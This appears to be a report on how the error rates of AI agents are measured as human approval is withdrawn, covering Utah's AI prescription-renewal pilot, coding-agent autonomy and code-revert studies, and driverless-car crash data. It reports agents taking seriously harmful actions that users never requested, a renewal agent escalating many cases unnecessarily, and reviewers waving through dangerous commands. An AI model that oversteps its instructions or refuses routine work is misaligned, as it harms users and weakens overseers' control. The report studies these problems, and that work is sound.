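A change like this can make a model much less useful even if it still distinguishes patients who will deteriorate from those who won't as well as before. Suppose a model catches 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. About half of its warnings are correct when 20.3% of patients deteriorate, but only 31% are correct when 10.1% do. The same would happen to an airline using an agent to flag fraudulent refund requests if fraud were half as common in live requests as in the old cases it had chosen for replay.

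#### No agreed method

Even in medicine, there is no standard way to run or report these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites another review from that year, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials varied widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance existed. Its own conclusions are similar, and it also found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models once clinicians start to use them.

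## Pilots in which people approve each action

Unlike a silent trial, a supervised pilot can affect the patients in it. Utah began one in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI agent renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state has published the contract and some of the results, and doctors have publicly argued with the state about both.

### How the Utah pilot works

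Renewing a prescription normally requires a licensed clinician. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), Utah agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more.

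A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent illnesses. If a renewal seems appropriate, it recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor (the contract calls this "escalation"). It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list has about 190 common medicines, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners.

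The contract divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase 1 is a supervised pilot. From phase 2 on, the agent acts alone and doctors look for its mistakes afterwards.

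The criteria for moving from one phase to the next are vague. Doctronic has to report how often the agent approves a request, how often doctors agree with it and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but the contract sets no minimum for any of these. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, contains the state's only public addition, which is that phase 1 must show "consistent safety" before phase 2 can start. A company and a regulator who both want the pilot to succeed could interpret that phrase loosely.

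The pilot has stayed in phase 1 longer than might be expected for so few patients. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after launch.

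### 250 patients, or 250 prescriptions in each drug class

Sources disagree about whether the first threshold is 250 patients, prescriptions or requests. The contract specifies 250 patients, and so does Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports the same and adds that later renewals in that class would be automatic. Drug Topics (2026) gives the threshold as the first 250 requests.

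The contract is the best evidence of what the parties agreed, so the threshold is probably 250 patients in total. But the office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the company and the state may have adopted a stricter count later.

The drug list sorts its medicines into at least nine broad classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If Politico meant these classes, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the agent acted alone in all of them. If it meant 250 patients in total, the pilot would review little more than one patient for each drug on the list. If 10 of those 250 take a blood thinner and the agent handles all 10 correctly, its failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

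The check would be weakest if it counted requests. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third medicine. Requests from one patient share the same medical history and any gaps in it, so 250 requests might contain far fewer than 250 independent cases.

Even 250 independent patients without a single failure would leave a failure rate of 1.2% possible, by the zero-failure bound.

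### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report its percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
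|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would renew on the information available | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Across all requests, including escalations, the first doctor agreed with the agent about 85% of the time.

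The 97% figure is hard to interpret because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To estimate how often doctors differ, the company would also have to send a second doctor some of the recommendations that the first one accepted, much as the airline had judges check a sample of its agreements.

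Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. That explains some of the gap, but probably not all. If the first doctors had objected at random, equally strict second doctors would have objected to about 9% of the disputed cases, but the second doctors actually objected to about a third. So the disputed cases seem to have been weaker than the rest, and some of the agent's recommendations lacked information that a careful doctor would want.

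In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, state officials made the related claim that doctors agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This result would be useful if pairs of doctors had judged the same random cases without seeing the agent's recommendation. The slides don't explain how agreement was measured, and in the disputed cases the second doctor usually disagreed with the first.

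The agent's error rate on renewals might then be 9%, 3% or something else, depending on whether a recommendation counts as an error when one doctor would have asked for more information or only when both would. Neither figure includes cases where the agent and the doctor made the same mistake. The sample was also small, and if it covered 250 recommendations, chance alone could move the 91% by about 3.5 points either way.

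#### How serious the disagreements were

Most of the 9% were requests for more information, such as a laboratory result, which are less alarming than a doctor finding a dangerous drug interaction. Doctronic also rated the risk in each disagreement using a published scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, lists the ratings after about three months as no risk, minor risk, or minor to moderate risk. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

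The ratings are mildly reassuring about common errors. They provide little evidence about an error that puts someone in hospital once in 5,000 renewals, because a pilot of this size would most likely contain no such case. The company also rated its own agent's disagreements. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation, and the slides list third-party validation of the data as an improvement to the pilot.

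#### What the same rates would mean in phase 2

If doctors' views stayed the same in phase 2, about 90 of the first 1,000 renewals would reach a pharmacy even though the first doctor to see them would have asked for more information. A second doctor wouldn't approve about 30 of those either. Under the contract, doctors would find them later and could call the patient.

Fierce Healthcare describes a looser phase 2, in which doctors check only 10% of cases. They would then miss about 81 of the 90. If they checked 100 renewals and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, ten times the limit from 1,000 clean checks. The state's April letter and the contract both say clinicians must review cases soon after the agent issues a prescription, so the 10% figure may be a mistake or a later change. Either way, the share of cases doctors check matters more than the exact length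 of phase 1.

Phase 3 is even less likely to find rare errors. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month, and one of them is a dangerous mistake. If doctors review a random 5–10% of renewals, they would see such a mistake about once every 10 to 20 months.

#### Escalations and tuning

Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were unnecessary. TechTarget reports that the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

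Tuning the agent to escalate less would make it different from the one the pilot tested. The 91% applies to requests where the agent favored renewal under its old settings, and tuning would add cases it now escalates as doubtful. Patients would benefit if tuning removed only the 87 unnecessary escalations in every 1,000 requests, but in practice it would also remove some of the 193 that doctors agreed needed a person. The company would need new phase 1 data to know how many.

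### The earlier 99.2%

Doctronic had reported much better results before the pilot. The contract cites a company study of 500 urgent-care video and phone visits, in which the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the founders concluded from the study that their system could handle renewals, and that Utah's Department of Commerce was also impressed by it. The company still cites the figure on its page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

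The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that performance fell in the field from its benchmark level.

The first difference is the task. A person with an urgent-care complaint, such as a sore throat, needs a diagnosis and a treatment. A person renewing a blood-pressure drug already has both, so the doctor has to decide whether the drug is still safe at this dose, which may depend on a kidney test from last month. An agent could be excellent at diagnosing and treating sore throats and still fail to ask for the kidney test.

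The pilots also used different scoring. The agent's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 urgent-care cases, so it differed in about 95, but the treatment plan failed to match in only 4. In at least 90 or so cases, the plans therefore counted as matching even though the agent and the clinician disagreed about the main diagnosis. That can be reasonable, because many minor infections get the same advice whatever their exact name, but it makes a match on the plan a fairly easy test. In the renewal pilot, by contrast, a doctor who wanted one more laboratory result counted as disagreeing.

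Expert reviewers judged that the agent had performed better in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed, so a disagreement did not always mean the agent had made an error.

Before the launch, the company could have run a more relevant test by replaying a clinic's old renewal requests and comparing the agent's decisions with what later happened to the patients. The contract has no replay or shadow stage for renewals. It goes from the urgent-care study to real patients, with a doctor approving each prescription. This approval step protected the patients, but the first evidence of how the agent handled renewals still came from their cases.

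### The dispute over the pilot

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the agent was in use. They rejected the idea that a renewal is routine paperwork, since doctors use renewals to adjust doses and look for side effects and new interactions. Without that check, the board argued, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

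If the board is right about this kind of harm, a five-month pilot is badly suited to finding it. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on an unadjusted dose may renew the prescription several times before anybody notices, and each renewal would look like a success in the pilot's data.

The state refused the next day. In its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce argued that a doctor reviewed every refill decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and it invited the board to review the data on agreement and escalations. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

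The state's argument is good for phase 1, but it does not extend to phases 2 and 3, where no doctor sees the prescription before the pharmacy does. Those later phases are the purpose of the pilot. The American College of Physicians addressed that transition in its own letter, which asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" of safety and effectiveness, with physician oversight and reporting of adverse events. Agreement with the company's own doctors would not meet that standard, because it is not independent evidence and doctors can agree with a renewal that later harms the patient.

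Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made much the same case as the board in May. It argued that renewals often need individual judgment, for example about an overdue laboratory test or a newly added medicine.

#### Mello's assessment

Mello's article appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, before the first results. Stanford Law School's summary credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the doctors' review and the automatic escalation of complex cases. It also objects that there was little evidence of the system's performance before deployment, and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the results of Doctronic's own evaluation. It adds that patients might lose a useful reason to see a doctor, since many physicians use an expiring prescription to bring people in for a check-up.

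The state has since answered part of this criticism by publishing the data sheet and commissioning an outside evaluation. The Utah Department of Commerce had promised to share findings when it announced the partnership in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The objection about prior evidence still stands because the urgent-care study remains a poor test of renewals.

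Mello also asked who would pay for an error. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Liability affects safety as well as fairness, because a company that pays for its agent's errors has a stronger reason to look for them.

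#### The red-team finding

Because people other than ordinary patients might use the agent, an outside team deliberately attacked it, a practice known as red-teaming, and found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances.

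Engineers can directly check a hard limit, such as the airline's rule about payees. Phase 1 could not have provided the same assurance, because someone who wants to trick the agent has little reason to try while a doctor reads every prescription, and more reason once the agent acts alone. The state's answer about typical users also does not address what an atypical user could do with the roughly 190 drugs the limit does not cover.

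#### Flecainide

Members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in its May memorandum to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. It also proposed new rules for other drugs:

- Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the agent should ask about signs of bleeding and planned procedures. Any positive answer would send the case to a doctor.
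- Short courses of steroids should never get an automatic renewal.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a recent blood test on file and see a doctor around day 90.

The state's later slides list one drug removed, presumably flecainide.

The pilot's statistics are unlikely to have led to this change, because with 250 patients and about 190 drugs, flecainide might not have come up at all. People who knew the drug found the problem by reading the list. This is the strongest practical argument for the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it first. It also suggests that the board's members could improve safety more by looking for dangerous cases than by reviewing agreement rates.

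### What the reviewing doctors could not see

In 91% of cases, the first doctor agreed that renewal was appropriate, but based that judgment on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new illness, the reviewing doctor might not know about it either.

The agent works from less information than a regular doctor has. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record would also show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. The May memorandum gives the example of a hospital that stopped a drug or changed its dose while the old prescription still looks active. The agent and a doctor reading its summary could both approve that renewal, which would count as an agreement.

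The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring either access to the full record or a free video visit for renewal. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these options and that the company record the reason if they refuse. A strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor.

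The office also argued that the drug list had already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. That seems overstated, because the list includes metformin and several statins, which the office cites earlier in the same memorandum as examples of drugs for which laboratory results matter. The list also includes chlorthalidone, for which the office then asked for a blood test.

The office's comparison with ordinary care is more persuasive. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each, and Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. An agent that asks every patient about side effects could be better than this, even if it is worse than a careful visit. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist or an emergency doctor meets the patient and the agent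 doesn't.

### How approval distorts the error rate

Approval protects patients, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. In Utah this happens for three separate reasons.

#### The doctor stops the error

Phase 1 had no serious incidents, but that result reflects the agent and the doctors together. It would have been the same whether the agent made no dangerous recommendations or made five and the doctors caught them all. To measure the agent alone, a deployer has to keep the agent's original proposals and count how many the reviewers changed. Utah does this, and its measurement is cleaner than most because the doctor gets involved only after the agent has finished.

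But a record of proposals can't show what would have happened to the patients if doctors hadn't stopped their renewals. Nearly all of them might have been fine, which would mean the doctors were too careful, or two might have had a bleed. The company's risk ratings are estimates because doctors have to judge how severe an error would have been if it had taken effect.

#### Attention

As in the airline's pilot, the agreement rate may be high partly because reviewers have stopped reading closely. If Utah's doctors noticed only 60% of the cases that deserved an objection, the true share of such cases would be 15% instead of 9%.

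There is some reason to expect the reviewing doctors' attention to decline. The office cited the queue of refills that get limited review to show how low the ordinary standard is, but the pilot asks its doctors to do the same kind of work. The agent's summary may make it easier to approve quickly. Users of GovTech's coding agents grew tired of constant approval requests, which suggests the problem isn't limited to medicine.

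The doctors would have renewed 91% of the cases the agent wanted to renew and only 31% of those it escalated. They were not approving everything, which suggests they were reading the cases. However, a doctor who followed the agent most of the time would produce a similar pattern. Using reviewers who didn't know the agent's decision would show whether the doctors were judging the cases themselves.

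A single figure for five months also hides any trend. If doctors objected to 14% of recommendations in January and 4% in May, either the agent improved or the doctors checked less carefully. The contract requires monthly reports with agreement rates, so the state should be able to look for such a change. Planting errors among the recommendations would help it tell the two explanations apart, but the contract doesn't provide for this.

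#### Who takes part

The office acknowledges in its May memorandum that the agent's real-world safety is still uncertain, partly because of "an unknown self-selection bias in users." Patients have to find the website, upload identification, photograph a bottle and agree to deal with an AI. Those who can do this may also describe their symptoms better than other patients. Drug Topics reports a related concern that the system might not work for patients without internet access or much technical skill.

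The bias could also go the other way, because the pilot may attract people who have no regular doctor, and their conditions may be less well controlled. So volunteers don't necessarily make the agent look better than it is, although those who can answer its questions clearly probably do.

The choice of cases is easier to assess. The list leaves out controlled substances and injectables, experts removed further risky drugs before the launch, and the agent sets aside 28% of requests. A reporter for Axios tried to renew a normally eligible prescription and ended up with a doctor. These precautions are medically sensible, but they mean that the 91% comes from the easier part of the work. Similarly, the agents in *READY or Not* did better on the verdicts they were confident about. If the company later adds injectable diabetes drugs, as Pavelle hopes, the result for pills will be a poor guide to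 how well the agent handles them.

### Utah's newer pilots

Mello warned of scope creep, in which accepting one limited use quickly leads to wider ones. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she describes most of the pilot's drugs as low-risk but expects AI's role to grow faster than people first intended.

Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines while Doctronic was still in phase 1. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a first threshold of 250 requests in the Legion Health pilot, and immediate escalation if a patient is pregnant or shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no mathematical reason to use 250 in both pilots, since missing a sign of suicidal thoughts is far more harmful than prescribing an unnecessary allergy pill.

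Three more pilots followed in October 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026):

- August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Clinicians review each one first and move to later review in subsequent phases.
- Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans in the initial phase.
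- Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, which includes prescribing certain medicines.

The last of these goes beyond renewals, since a patient may receive a drug that no doctor has prescribed to them before. Doctronic's results therefore provide little support for it, even if one accepts the 97% figure.

### Comparing the agent with ordinary care

Much of the argument in Utah is about whether the agent is worse than the care patients would otherwise get. The pilot can't show this because it has no comparison group. Doctors objected to 9% of the agent's renewals, which might be a bad result, but the same doctors might object to 15% of the renewals from an ordinary clinic.

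A randomized pilot would keep volunteers' enthusiasm for AI from biasing the comparison between the agent and the usual process. Everyone who asks for an AI renewal would agree to take part, and software would randomly assign half of them to the agent and half to the usual process, so both groups would consist of volunteers. Doctors could still approve each of the agent's proposals. Reviewers who don't know which process handled a case would judge both sets against the full health record, and researchers would follow the patients for several months to count missed doses and hospital visits. The result might not hold for people who would never volunteer.

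A study comparing the agent's renewals with ordinary ones would need a manageable number of patients, but more than Utah's plan provides. If 5% of ordinary renewals and 7% of the agent's contained an error, the study would need about 2,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Phases 1 and 2 of Utah's plan together cover 1,250 patients and have no comparison group. Comparing rates of rare injuries would take far more patients.

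Large health systems could run such a study more easily than Doctronic, because they already handle ordinary renewals and hold the patients' full records. In October, Utah signed agreements with two of them, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. They will test AI tools with oversight from third-party evaluators and report back (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). One planned project is an improved system for medication refills.

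## Error rates measured as agents are allowed to act alone

Utah wrote the stages of its pilot into a contract. People who use coding agents usually widen an agent's authority by changing a setting, without checking whether the agent has met a set requirement. These agents leave logs, and much of their work ends up in public code, so researchers can study what happens once people stop approving their actions.

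### How much users let agents do alone

The main source on this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action unless the user had changed the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

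Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in, instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of error. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had the help they needed. People who distrust the agent may also quit before their 750th session, which would raise the later approval figure even if nobody came to trust the agent more.

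In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Far more often, after about 46% of prompts, they let it finish and then objected. Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3% of turns.

#### Approvals that check very little

Newer figures make the approvals look less valuable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

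The company tested whether people were reading the requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers in a mock environment have less to lose than developers working on their own files, so real users may be more careful. Even so, the 60% catch rate assumed earlier for the airline's clerks looks too high.

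The company also compared real sessions in auto mode with those using manual approval, drawing on data from May and June 2026. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval and blocks actions it classifies as risky. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

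Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions was flagged, so neither is a field error rate. Users also chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

#### Irreversible actions

The February study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and found some sign of human involvement in 73%. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

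The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, and a single job can involve many actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session had about four turns of roughly ten actions each. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, there would be about one irreversible action for every three sessions. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different products. A deployer should still count irreversible actions per case.

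#### Success judged from the transcript

The study of expertise comes closer to measuring errors. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript and judged whether the user got what they wanted. Of the sessions in which software workers produced code, 89% succeeded at least partly, but only 34% reached "verified success", which also required hard evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation.

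The failure rate is therefore 11% or 66%, depending on the definition. The 66% figure is surely too high, since a satisfied user may close the window without comment, and the 11% figure is right only if half-finished work counts as success. Anthropic could not see whether the code worked later or whether anyone kept it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Baumann and colleagues' analysis of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version.

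### What happens to agent-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which someone with permission either merges into the project or closes. The merge rate is the easiest outcome to measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports a merge rate of 76.8% for 31,268 pull requests by agents and 82.8% for 6,135 by people.

A rejected pull request is not necessarily an agent's error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Merged requests have not necessarily been checked, either. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 78% of merged agent requests and 58% of merged human ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged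 or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback or reviewer's edits in 288 of 364 merged agent requests.

When someone else does review the work, agents' requests are approved less often than people's, but approved requests are merged at nearly the same rate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent requests with 953 human ones. A third party approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Of those approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged.

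The comparison also depends on which projects the agents work in. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at requests to change the files that configure servers and networks. It identified 27,842 requests that agents wrote without disclosure and 10,779 with disclosure. The undisclosed requests had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points above that of human requests overall, but 4 points below that of human requests in the same project. Agents seem to have done more of their work in projects that accept most requests.

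#### Reverts and later fixes

A revert, which undoes a merged change, is better evidence of an error. Another sign is a later change that repairs the first one. The table also includes figures from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), and Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), which describes one of the company's own projects.

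| Source | Agent changes | What counts as an error | Agents | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | 267 by Claude Code | Reverted within 90 days | 10.5% | 11.5% of human changes |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Claude Code commits (saved changes) | Reverted | 1.1% | About 1.6% of human commits |
| Microsoft | 535 by Copilot | A later change labelled as a revert | 0.6% | 0.8% of 4,251 other changes |
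| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 by five agents | A verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% of 4,063 human changes |

Within each study, agents' changes were reverted about as often as other changes or somewhat less. Revert rates in the comparison groups range from 0.8% to 11.5% across the studies, a much larger difference than any between agents and people. This range must come largely from differences in the projects chosen and in how reverts were identified, so an airline could not use any of these percentages to estimate its own agent's revert rate.

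By contrast, a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes needed fixing more often than people's. The researchers looked for later changes that were labelled as fixes and touched the same files, then used a language model to decide whether each one repaired the original change. When a person checked the model's positive verdicts, 90% were right. Among projects with changes by both agents and people, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the agents' rate is based on 74 changes.

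Counting reverts and counting fixes can give conflicting results because they catch different errors. Maintainers revert changes they don't want and fix changes that are useful but faulty. If agents mostly make small mistakes in wanted changes, both results could be right.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* offers evidence against a higher defect rate for Claude Code. When people fixed a bug, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. But the paper counts only fixes made by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made about 70% of the fixes to its own work, so this method may miss most of them.

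#### How the method decides the result

Some researchers measure how long code lasts before anyone changes it. Published studies disagree on whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to find out why. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways that other researchers might reasonably have chosen.

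Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of statistical method changed the size of that difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent designed to work alone, the result depended on the method. When each line counted as an independent case, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Once the team allowed for lines in the same project changing together, that fell to 3, which is no more than chance would produce. Treating those lines as independent is the same mistake as counting passengers from one cancelled flight as independent refund cases.

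Even a settled finding on how long agents' code survives would not establish its error rate, since code may last because it is good or because nobody has looked at it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) separates corrections from other changes. Across 182 projects, agents' code did not consistently need more maintenance overall, but it needed more corrections and introduced more security weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues found that simple keyword rules for telling corrections from other changes agreed poorly with human judges, while language models agreed with the judges about as well as two people agree with each other.

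### Three companies with a published denominator

Microsoft's figures come from dotnet/runtime, the core of a programming platform with millions of users. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked Copilot for 878 changes. They merged 535, closed 253 without merging them, and had not yet decided on the other 90. They merged 67.9% of the changes they decided on, compared with 87.1% for changes from Microsoft employees.

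Three of the 535 merged changes were later reverted. With so few events, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The figure is also weak evidence of how an agent would perform alone, because a maintainer chose each task and reviewers could reject the result. Two-thirds of the lines Copilot added were tests, compared with half for people, and a faulty test does less damage than a faulty program. Microsoft warns that the agent's tasks were more bounded than people's.

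The project's most useful result for other deployers may be the improvement that followed better preparation. At first, the agent could not download the packages it needed to build and test its work, and 38.1% of its changes succeeded. After the team fixed this and wrote instructions for the agent, the success rate rose to 69%. Some of the increase may have come from better models or task selection. The team would not have learned about the blocked downloads from a benchmark score.

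Human review declined at a second company as its agents did more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The revert rate stayed flat or declined slightly.

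This is the best evidence so far that an organisation can relax human review without a sudden rise in visible failures. Automated tools were reviewing 84% of requests by the end, so the organisation had replaced some of the checking rather than dropped it. But the number of requests had tripled, so a steady revert rate still meant many more reverts. With fewer people reading the code, fewer errors may have been noticed. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

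Outside ordinary programming, it is harder to find published reports that give the total number of actions an agent took, which is needed to calculate an error rate. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that helps Tencent run its recommendation systems, for instance by preparing data and starting training jobs. Over 78 days and three lines of business, the agent made 1,624 tool calls. About 78.6% succeeded, 5.1% were waiting for something, and 16.3% ended in an error.

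An error here is a failed call, so the figure is closer to a count of breakdowns than of bad decisions. Starting the wrong training job would count as a success if the call went through, and a failed call would count as an error even if the agent recovered from it. Ao and colleagues, who built the system, give no error rate for the work people did before it was introduced.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer record of gradual rollout than office agents, and regulators control more of the process. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A second state agency decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The state can take permits back, as it did after a Cruise collision in 2023.

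Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. It won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco in 2023, and added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta over the next two years. Each new city changes the mix of situations the cars face, so a good record on the wide streets of Phoenix is only partial evidence of how they will perform in San Francisco.

A peer-reviewed study published by Waymo's researchers in 2025 compared the company's cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. It covered 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January of that year, and counted any crash of a given severity as an error, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were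 96% less common, with an uncertainty range of 87% to 99%.

That mileage is enough to settle the question for injuries in general, at least in those cities. The result for serious injuries is less precise because it rests on fewer crashes. The mileage is too small to settle the question for deaths, since it is only about a fifth of RAND's 275-million-mile minimum. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so more than half the time they would cover it without causing any. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another one. A count that ignores fault includes this death, although better driving by the Waymo car could hardly have prevented it.

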